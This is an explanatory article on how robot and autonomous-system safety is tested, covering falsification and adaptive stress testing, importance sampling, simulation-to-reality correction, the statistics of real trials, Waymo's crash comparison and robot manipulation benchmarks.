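Waiting a second brings the person closer to the robot, so the search continues from the second try. Walking faster takes her further away, so the search goes back and tries a slower speed, which produces a violation. If the oracle had reported only pass or fail, the first three tries would have looked the same, and the search would have had no way to tell which change to build on.

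A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a scenario that is worse for the robot than all its neighbours but still not a failure. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a step in the wrong direction, with probability

exp(−β × increase in robustness value),

where a larger β makes the search less adventurous. With β = 5, it would have accepted the third try about 20% of the time.

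Real scenarios have many more settings because the person can change speed and direction at every moment, so the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the length of the test. Some algorithms handle this by building a scenario step by step and reusing promising beginnings, but this usually requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

Falsification also tends to keep finding the same failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the method's main drawback because other possible failures go unexplored. Engineers can fix the fault and search again, but the number of searches that find a failure does not show how often the robot would fail in a home.

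### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A search that only minimises the distance between robot and person may end with a person sprinting at the robot in the dark, which is a real failure but not a very useful one, because it hardly ever happens. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s from 35 m away. A learning algorithm controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and searches for the most likely events that lead to a collision.

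The algorithm learns from a score. At each step, it loses points according to how unlikely its action was, measured by the logarithm of the action's probability. If the test ends without a failure, it also loses a very large number of points (100,000 in the crosswalk example). Any collision therefore scores better than none, and a likely collision scores better than an unlikely one.

Logarithms work here because adding them is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a care robot hits someone after three small sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The sequence has a probability of 0.001, which gives a score of −6.9. In another test, the robot hits someone after one enormous error with a probability of 0.0001, between two ordinary steps with a probability of 0.9 each. That sequence scores −9.4, so the algorithm ranks the run of small errors higher, and engineers should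 fix that failure first.

Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure gives an upper limit on the probability of every other failure, but this limit applies to each sequence of events separately. Ten thousand sequences with a probability of one in a million each would add up to a 1% chance of failure. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it can settle on a less likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning to find failures that were more likely than those found by an earlier tree-search method, so a limit based on the tree search would have been too low.

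The method has a good record of finding faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system.

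### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Counting failures in random runs, as in statistical model checking, is slow when failures are rare. Suppose someone steps out right in front of a care robot on 1 trip in 1,000, and the robot hits the person in 20% of those cases and never hits anyone otherwise. The failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per trip. A simulation of 10,000 trips would produce two collisions on average, and about one such simulation in seven would produce none.

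Importance sampling makes the dangerous situation common and then corrects for having done so. The engineer has someone step out in half of the runs instead of one in 1,000. Each of those runs gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.

In 1,000 runs, someone steps out about 500 times and the robot hits about 100 people. The estimate is

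100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002,

which is the right answer. Its typical error is about a tenth of its value. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 555,000 runs to be as precise.

Runs the engineer thought were safe can badly distort the estimate. In the example, an ordinary trip has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. If the robot hit someone on just one ordinary trip, the estimate would jump from 0.0002 to about 0.0022. If the engineer had made only one run in 1,000 an ordinary trip, its weight would be 999, and a single collision could make the estimate absurdly high. More probably, the robot would hit no one on that trip, and the estimate would be too low.

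*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) caps the weights by always drawing a fixed share of runs from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. The paper then derives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence after any number of runs. In a cruise control test, where a car must brake behind another, ten times as many runs brought this bound about ten times closer to the true probability, compared with about three times closer for ordinary simulation.

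However, the guaranteed limit is initially far above the estimate. For the care robot, the formula gives a limit of about 1.8% after 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, while the estimate is 0.02%. The limit is higher because it must account for failures on ordinary trips that the runs happened to miss. By the same formula, importance sampling would typically give a lower limit than ordinary simulation on this example only after about half a million runs. The method is therefore excellent for getting a quick estimate, but much less useful for getting a guarantee quickly.

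Both kinds of figure also depend on the assumption that people step out on 1 trip in 1,000. If the real rate is 1 in 200, the robot will hit people five times as often. No number of simulated runs can show this, so someone has to observe people in their homes to find the real rate.

### When no test fails

A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 random runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. More runs reduce that chance, but never to zero. This calculation doesn't apply to a falsification search that finds nothing, because the search doesn't sample scenarios at random. It may have covered only scenarios where the robot doesn't fail.

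Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures that don't need probabilities. One of these, dispersion, is the size of the largest gap between tests. In the corridor example, at a walking speed of 0.8 m/s, the robot comes too close if the person waits between 0.7 and 2.3 seconds, so tests at 0, 2.5 and 5 seconds would all pass. Tests one second apart would be sure to catch the fault because the dangerous range is 1.6 seconds wide, but a tester would have to know that width in advance to be sure. Keeping gaps small also takes too many tests when there are many settings, since ten values for each of 20 settings make 10²⁰ scenarios.

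Simulated tests cannot reveal a failure that the simulator cannot produce, however many scenarios they cover. For example, if the simulator treats a glass door as an ordinary wall, the simulated laser scanner will detect the door every time, though a real scanner may miss it. Engineers can only discover this kind of error by comparing the simulator with reality.

### Does success in simulation predict success in reality?

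Simulated and real results are hard to compare for learned policies because these policies react to small differences in what they see and touch, and simulators represent friction, soft materials and sensor noise imperfectly. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which changes in lighting and camera position reduced success rates by 30 to 50%. A simulator with the wrong lighting could therefore underestimate a good policy's success rate.

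SIMPLER, which Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential attempt to use simulation to predict the real performance of policies trained on real data. The team tuned the simulated arm until it moved like the real one and edited images of the real scene into the simulated camera view. They judged the simulator by two measures. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 when real success rises with simulated success in roughly a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures only ranking mistakes, where simulation puts two policies in the wrong order. The size of a mistake is the difference in real success between the two policies, and the measure averages the largest mistake involving each policy over all policies.

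Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real trials, and in 60%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points. The three policies' worst ranking errors are therefore 0, 5 and 5 points, with a mean of 3.3 points. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.96. Both results look very good, even though the simulator underestimates every policy's success rate by 10 to 20 points.

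In that example, a developer could use the simulator with some confidence to choose the best of three policies, but one who needed a robot to succeed at least 75% of the time would wrongly reject the best policy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that SIMPLER's rankings of vision-language-action models matched the real rankings, and that several later studies also found good correlations. These findings are mostly about rank order. Yang and colleagues recommend also measuring the difference between simulated and real success rates directly, and comparing the robot's paths in simulation and in reality.

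Some later studies replaced the physics simulator with a learned video model. The model receives the robot's commands and generates the camera images that should follow, and the policy responds to these images as if they were real. Setting up a new kitchen can take only a photograph or a written description, whereas a physics simulator needs the shape, weight and friction of every object. But a video model can generate physically impossible events, such as a packet appearing in the gripper after the robot has missed it. Badithela and colleagues report growing evidence that policy rankings in video models agree with real-world rankings. They leave it to future work to find out how well the models predict the results of individual trials.

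### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues accept that the simulator will be wrong and measure by how much. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. An engineer picks 50 of these scenarios at random and sets them up with the real robot. In these 50, the policy succeeds 72% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, so the simulator is 12 points too optimistic. The corrected estimate is

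70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%.

This is slightly lower than the 60% from the real trials alone. Simulated performance was slightly better on those 50 scenarios than on the full set, which suggests they were easier than average.

The method, called SureSim, also gives a confidence interval, a range that contains the policy's true average score with a stated probability. As long as the engineer draws the real and simulated scenarios at random from the same population, a poor simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. Simulation helps if the paired real and simulated results differ by about the same amount each time. With plenty of simulated trials and scores that vary equally in both settings, the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator unless the correlation between paired results is above 0.5.

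The team tried this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could do the same with other objects. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. For π₀, a more general policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects, the reduction was over 20%.

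These savings are modest and can easily disappear. The result for π₀ came from placing objects at four starting positions, one of which was difficult. The correlation between paired results was 0.59. When the team left out the difficult position but kept the same robot, policy and simulator, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. Evidently the simulator predicted that one position was harder than the others, but little else about which attempts would succeed.

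Running more simulations cannot make the interval narrower than the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the number of real trials. For π₀ at the four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

The guarantee is also less secure in practice than in theory. The extra simulated objects came from online collections and had no physical counterparts in the laboratory, so they were not strictly from the same population as the 120 real ones. The researchers removed objects of obviously different kinds, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

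The method estimates average performance, so it can miss rare failures even with perfect sampling. A care robot that injures someone once in 10,000 tasks has a 99.4% chance of completing 60 real trials without an injury. If the simulator also missed the fault, the simulated and real results would agree in every pair, and the correction would be zero.

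## How many real trials does a claim about a robot need?

The number depends on the claim. Ten trials of each policy can be enough to show that one works and the other doesn't. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles. Badithela and colleagues report that researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, because someone often has to reset the scene and record the outcome after each one.

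### Comparing two policies

Suppose policy A delivers a packet of pasta in 18 of 20 trials and policy B in 14 of 20. Their observed success rates are 90% and 70%, but another 20 trials would probably give different figures. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. Wilson's method, a common choice for success counts, gives 70% to 97% for A and 48% to 85% for B. Both policies could therefore have a true success rate of 80%.

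A direct comparison can sometimes detect a difference between two policies even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test makes that comparison. Together, the two policies failed 8 times in 40 trials, and there are 76,904,685 ways to distribute eight failures among 40 trials. In 9,040,770 of them, or 11.8%, A has two failures or fewer. Counting equally uneven splits in B's favour doubles this to about 24%. Two equally good policies would therefore produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

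The trials therefore show neither that A is better nor that the policies are equal. The difference would have passed the test only if B had succeeded 11 times or fewer. If the true success rates are 90% and 70%, an engineer needs about 70 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 90% and 85%, the engineer needs over 700 trials of each.

Very large differences need few trials. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies for putting a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. In a pilot, Cowling adapted the same vision-language-action model to the task in two ways. Training 0.07% of the model's parameters led to 0 successes in 10 attempts and training 16.7% led to 9 in 10, so ten attempts each were plenty to establish the difference. Across all the amounts of training data he tried, the first method succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts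 and the second in 130 of 200.

### When nothing goes wrong

A robot that completes every trial still has an unknown failure rate. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

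p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 20 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 14% (the rule gives 15% because it is less accurate for small *n*). After 300, it could be 1%. A care robot that does ten tasks a day and fails at 1% of them fails about every ten days. That may be tolerable if the failure is a dropped packet, but hardly if it is a missed emergency call. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the robot would need 30,000 clean trials, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

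One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Supporting a 1% limit with one failure takes 473 trials.

### Trials that are worth less than they seem

These calculations rest on two assumptions that may not hold for robots. The first is that trials are independent, so that once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one trial does not help predict the next. The second is that conditions stay the same, both during the trials and afterwards.

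Trials can easily lose their independence when they repeat a few set-ups. Suppose an engineer places the pasta at ten positions and runs 30 trials at each, and the robot's success depends entirely on the position. The 300 trials then give only ten independent results. If all of them succeed, the robot could still fail at about 26% of the positions in the kitchen.

Cowling measured how repeatable real trials are by running the same trained policy twice on the same ten ball positions. Across 12 pairs of tests, the number of successes differed by 2 out of 10 on average. Of the 120 individual outcomes, 40 changed, close to the 44 expected from independent trials. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for some policies. But one version of Diffusion Policy, a method that generates movements by gradually removing noise, succeeded 7 times out of 10 and then only twice when Cowling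 retested it six days later. The variance across its repeat tests was about 2.2 times what independent trials would produce. The evidence for this extra variation is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but if the figure is right, 300 trials provide about as much information as 136 independent ones.

Changes in lighting can undermine the second assumption. In another of Cowling's experiments, Diffusion Policy started moving the arm in 16 of 50 attempts under bright light, but in only 2 of 50 under dim light. A robot tested at midday may therefore need new trials for the evening.

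A developer who retrains a robot's policy also can't simply count the old version's 300 failure-free trials as evidence for the new one. Cowling trained four versions of a small vision-language-action model, SmolVLA, on the same 50 demonstrations with the same settings. The versions differed only in the random choices made during training, yet they succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts.

The count of failures may be wrong. When Cowling compared his scoring sheet with recordings of 1,340 attempts, the two disagreed on 27, or 2%. At that rate, 300 trials would include about six misrecorded outcomes, enough to hide failures that would invalidate a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Anyone making such a claim needs to check the recordings of apparent successes.

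### Stopping early

Robot trials are expensive, so engineers want to stop once the answer is clear. In an ordinary test, stopping then increases the risk of a false conclusion. A robot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the test above by completing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineer responds to one failure by extending the test to 473 trials, the robot's overall chance of passing rises to about 7.5%, although either test alone would have limited it to 5%.

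Comparisons have the same problem. If two policies are equally good and an engineer runs an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points during the trials, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 19%.

Sequential tests allow an engineer to check after every trial without this inflation. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The engineer starts with an evidence score of 1 and runs both policies once. The score is then multiplied by

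1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result),

where a success counts as 1, a failure as 0, and ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method chooses ξ using only earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, a pair that only the new policy completes multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair that only the old one completes halves it. If the results match, the score stays the same.

The engineer declares the new policy better if the score ever reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the expected score never rises above its starting value of 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the engineer has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, however often they check the score.

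With ξ = 0.5, eight wins and no losses are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. If A succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and B in 14, the results are not enough. At best, both of A's failures coincide with failures by B, which leaves A with four wins and no losses. Even the largest permitted bets would then raise the score to only 2⁴ = 16.

### Giving partial credit

Scoring a trial only as a success or failure discards information about partial progress. If one policy completes six of a task's eight steps and another completes two, both count as failures, and the evidence score doesn't change. With partial credit, their results are 0.75 and 0.25, and with ξ = 0.5 the evidence score is multiplied by 1.25.

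Snyder and colleagues tried this on existing data from robots doing long kitchen and workshop tasks:

| | All planned trials | Earlier sequential test, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five real tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE's headline savings of up to 70% against the full set of trials and up to 50% against the earlier sequential test come from simulation. On real robots, the savings were 43% and 24%. An older general-purpose method with partial credit did slightly better on the real robots, needing 260 trials, so most of the benefit on these tasks comes from partial credit rather than the new test in particular. The savings also depend on the planned number of trials, and Snyder and colleagues describe the 50 per policy on each real task as arbitrary.

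Partial credit also changes the claim. A robot that always carries the pasta to the kitchen doorway and drops it there may get a higher average score than one that sometimes delivers it and sometimes never starts. Developers trying to improve a policy may reasonably prefer the first robot, but it never delivers the pasta to its user.

Stopping early also leaves less evidence for other purposes. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, N-SCORE reached a result after 12 trials of each policy. Twelve trials may be enough to rank two policies, but even 12 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

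### The Toyota study

Those data came from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study and a good example of careful testing. The team tested whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has already trained on many others. They trained policies called large behaviour models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

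The team ran 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones, with 50 real trials per policy for each task in each set of conditions. They tested every policy on the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next, and randomised the order of the policies each time. This spread the effects of gradual changes in lighting or wear across all the policies. The tester restored each arrangement by matching the camera's view to a reference image.

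That person also didn't know which policy was running. Blinding matters because someone who expects the new policy to win might stop a competing policy a little sooner when it runs into trouble, or judge success more generously. Cowling ran and scored his own trials without blinding and lists this among his study's limitations. At Toyota, other staff checked the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those they checked.

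After further training, the broadly trained policies outperformed the single-task ones on average across tasks. They needed only a fifth to a third as much data to match them on a new task. They were also more robust to changed conditions. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, but on 10 of 16 when the team altered things such as lighting, textures and camera positions.

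Even 50 trials per task can be too few to establish a difference in success rates. Of five difficult real tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, only two showed a significant difference. Scoring with partial credit raised that number to four. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals from 50 trials are generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warn that many robotics papers "may be measuring statistical noise".

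After the trials, the team found and disclosed a coding error that had incorrectly scaled some of the data during the initial training. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they retrained a model and tested it in simulation. The error made little difference under normal conditions, and the corrected model did better under changed ones. This suggests that the error didn't create the reported advantage, although nobody has confirmed that on the real robots.

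A more important limitation is that the intervals apply only to the particular trained policies and leave out random variation between training runs. Cowling's four versions of SmolVLA show how large that variation can be. The team would have to train each kind of policy several times to account for it, because more trials of the same policies would not capture it.

### Demonstrating that deaths are rare

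Serious harm should be so uncommon that ordinary testing cannot measure it. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out what this means for driverless cars. They started from the US rate for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the rule of three gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

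A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Even a good car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. A car ten times safer has a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

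Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Their argument still allows for gathering the evidence afterwards, but the public then bears the risk while the miles accumulate.

### The crash record of driverless cars

One fleet has now driven almost that far. In September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, published a comparison covering more than 270 million miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The baseline is the crash rate of human drivers on surface streets, according to Waymo's safety hub, and covers the same areas over the same period, according to an earlier edition (Waymo, 2026). The comparison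 counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones. With counts this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the human baseline is right, the reduction would be between 79% and 85%, allowing only for random variation.

The result for serious injuries is based on fewer crashes, so chance could have affected it more. Waymo's announcement gives only the percentage, not the number of crashes.

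Waymo's total does not show how close it is to passing Kalra and Paddock's test, because the test requires miles without a death and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Their human death rate also covers all US roads, including motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's baseline covers city streets. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system, so the total may also combine versions with different failure rates.

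Most doubts about the comparison concern its fairness and scope. Waymo produced it and has a commercial interest in the result, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates considered the data behind an earlier edition of the comparison incomplete.

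The human baseline is also harder to measure than Waymo's own crashes, because human drivers don't report every minor collision and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Comparisons of serious injuries and airbag deployments are more trustworthy, even though they involve fewer crashes, because those crashes are less likely to be overlooked. Together, the comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these five cities. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, or about how the cars would perform on an unmapped country road.

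## How do benchmarks compare robots?

When two laboratories test robots separately, one robot may score 90% and the other 70% only because the second laboratory used heavier packets or dimmer lights. Benchmarks reduce such differences by fixing the test conditions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) catalogues 160 robot benchmarks, which differ widely in what they hold constant.

### What the organisers have to fix

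The more of a benchmark the organisers fix, the easier it is to repeat a result, but the fewer real situations the result covers. To fix the task, they have to specify the scene as well as the instruction. Yang and colleagues give the example of "retrieve the mug", which is easy if the mug is in front of the robot and much harder if it is in a closed cupboard, because the robot has to work out where to look.

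*UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the objects and their starting positions, using a grid of 5 cm squares on the table. Before each trial, an operator puts every object back using a reference picture and a list of positions. A robot could do well in those layouts and badly in others, so some trials use objects and positions that were not in the training demonstrations. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) fixes the random process that generates the scenes instead of the scenes. Two robots can then face identical scenes or different samples from the same range.

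Varying the scene can greatly change a policy's score. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading policy averaged 22.0 points out of 100 in standard simulated scenes, but 1.6 when the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects varied at random.

If a benchmark runs every policy on the same robot body, the body cannot explain a difference in scores, but the ranking may not hold for other robots. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked five vision-language-action models on each of four robots. Agreement among the four rankings was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each robot had its own set of tasks, so either the tasks or the robot bodies could have caused the disagreement.

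The rules on training data matter at least as much. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed no training on the specific task, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task. In a separate track, they gave each model 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. The model π₀.₅ succeeded in 93.6% of these trials on a two-armed robot. The two tracks used different tasks, so training explains only part of this gap.

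A benchmark must also define when an attempt ends. According to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), RoboDojo's simulator stops as soon as its success check passes. A robot could therefore get full marks for stacking two bowls that it would have knocked over a moment later. Wang and colleagues score the final state after everything has come to rest. This is closer to what a user cares about, but a person has to review every recording.

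### Competitions, test methods and shared objects

Competitions bring robots to one place and set them the same challenge. RoboCup, an annual competition that began in 1997, is best known for robot football and also has a league for household tasks. In 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge on a mock disaster site. The robots had eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Teams earned a point for each task, and the fastest time broke ties. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won by completing all eight in under 45 minutes.

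These events compared whole robot systems, including their batteries, radio links and human operators, and developers could not simply show their best video. However, each team had only two runs at the DARPA course, far too few to separate skill from luck. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) also points out that competitions usually cover a narrow set of tasks and may tie the evaluation to a particular date.

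The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed test methods for response robots, which search collapsed buildings or inspect suspicious packages. Each method isolates one ability. In one, a robot repeatedly crosses a field of uneven wooden blocks while testers record its progress. Any laboratory can build the same field, so testers can compare robots on that ability across places and years. Isolating one ability makes the test less realistic, so a robot that crosses the blocks well may still get lost in a building.

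In 2015, researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley introduced the YCB set, a standard collection of everyday items such as food packages, kitchenware and tools, along with digital models of them. Two laboratories can use it to test their grippers on the same mustard bottle, although their robots, lighting and layouts may still differ.

### Simulated benchmarks

Five simulated benchmarks are especially common in research on learned policies: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv (the software for SIMPLER), RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0.

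| Benchmark | What the robot does | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | One arm moves household objects, in sets of tasks that vary the layout, the objects or the goal, or that take several steps | Success rate for each set |
| CALVIN | One arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light and blocks follows five instructions in a row | Average number completed before the first failure |
| SimplerEnv | Simulated copies of two real robots do short tasks, such as picking up a can | Success rate |
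| RoboCasa | A robot works in many different kitchens, from opening a door to longer chores | Success rate |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms do tasks such as handing over or stacking objects | Success rate in tidy scenes and in randomly varied ones |

These scores are not interchangeable. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of following each CALVIN instruction. On average, it completes

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7

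instructions out of five. If its chance per instruction falls to 80%, the average falls to 2.7. A modest loss of reliability therefore costs a whole instruction, because a robot that fails early never gets to try the rest.

The benchmarks also have different purposes. Chen and colleagues describe LIBERO as a test of lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot can keep learning new tasks, although many researchers now use it to compare success rates. SimplerEnv is meant to produce simulated results that predict real ones. Its tasks, as listed in *GIFT* (2026), include opening a drawer and placing an apple in it, and putting a carrot on a plate. On one of its two robots, researchers test policies both in scenes that match the real camera view and in altered versions of those scenes.

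### Blind comparisons across laboratories

RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, standardizes the type of robot arm but lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. A central server assigns the evaluator two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. Conditions have to match only within a pair, so laboratories don't have to reproduce each other's scenes.

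The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength. It predicts that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose policies A, B and C meet in pairs, 30 times per pair. A wins 22 of its 30 comparisons with B and 22 of its 30 with C, and B wins 22 of its 30 with C. A computer adjusts the strengths until each policy's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. In this case, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit:

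| Comparison | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 × 4/6 = 20 | 22 |
| A over C | 30 × 4/5 = 24 | 22 |
| B over C | 30 × 2/3 = 20 | 22 |

A's predicted total is 20 + 24 = 44, which equals its actual total of 22 + 22. B's totals also match at 30, and C's at 16. The predictions for individual pairs don't match exactly, because one number per policy cannot reproduce every result. But a single number lets the model rank two policies that were never compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

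The model treats all comparisons as if they happened under the same conditions, but evaluators may choose their own tasks. If policy A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and policy B 40%, then A succeeds while B fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 16%. On a task so hard that they succeed 6% and 4% of the time, those figures fall to about 5.8% and 3.8%, so a comparison gives much less information about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model to estimate, from the preferences alone, how difficult different types of task are and how well each policy suits them.

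RoboArena tested its method on seven policies in 612 paired comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task. The resulting 4,284 rollouts provided a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than those from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The test somewhat favours RoboArena because the paired comparisons used the same tasks and laboratories as the reference, while the conventional evaluation did not.

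A preference can also reflect more than success. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently, though a frail user might well prefer the slower one.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They ranked the systems by whether each succeeded, and estimated each task's difficulty at the same time. The systems included three general-purpose AI models as well as the five robot policies. GPT-6 Astra came first on one robot arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on two other robots.

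Even this many comparisons did not settle every ranking. The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two of the robots, the two rankings matched on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. On the third, a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they matched on only 59%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### RoboDojo and its human reference

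RoboDojo controls the conditions much more tightly than RoboArena. Its real-robot part has 18 tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in total. Developers get 100 demonstrations of each task for training. Before a trial, the operator matches the scene to a reference image, as the Toyota testers did. Three people then score the recording without knowing which policy they are watching.

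Chen and colleagues also try to keep developers from tuning policies to the published layouts. They test submitted policies on hidden layouts and require developers who want a verified place on the leaderboard to release the trained policy and its code.

The benchmark includes an unusual human reference, in which experts with over 1,500 hours of practice controlled the same robots remotely. They completed every real task in every trial. This shows that the robots' arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for the tasks, so the policies fail because of how they control the robots. As of 3 July 2026, the best of the ten policies, π₀.₅, had succeeded in 12.8% of its trials (23 of 180), and the lowest-ranked had never succeeded.

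Newer results are much better but still far from the human reference. *SLA* (2026) reports success rates for a single policy that runs on all three robots:

| Robot | Best policy in July | SLA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX X5 | 13.3% | 38.3% | 100% |
| Piper | 21.7% | 53.3% | 100% |

The averages don't show how much success varied by task. On the ARX X5, SLA stored an object in a safe in every trial but never succeeded at making bread. On the third robot, the Piper X, it sorted objects correctly in 40% of trials but never capped a pen or hung up mugs.

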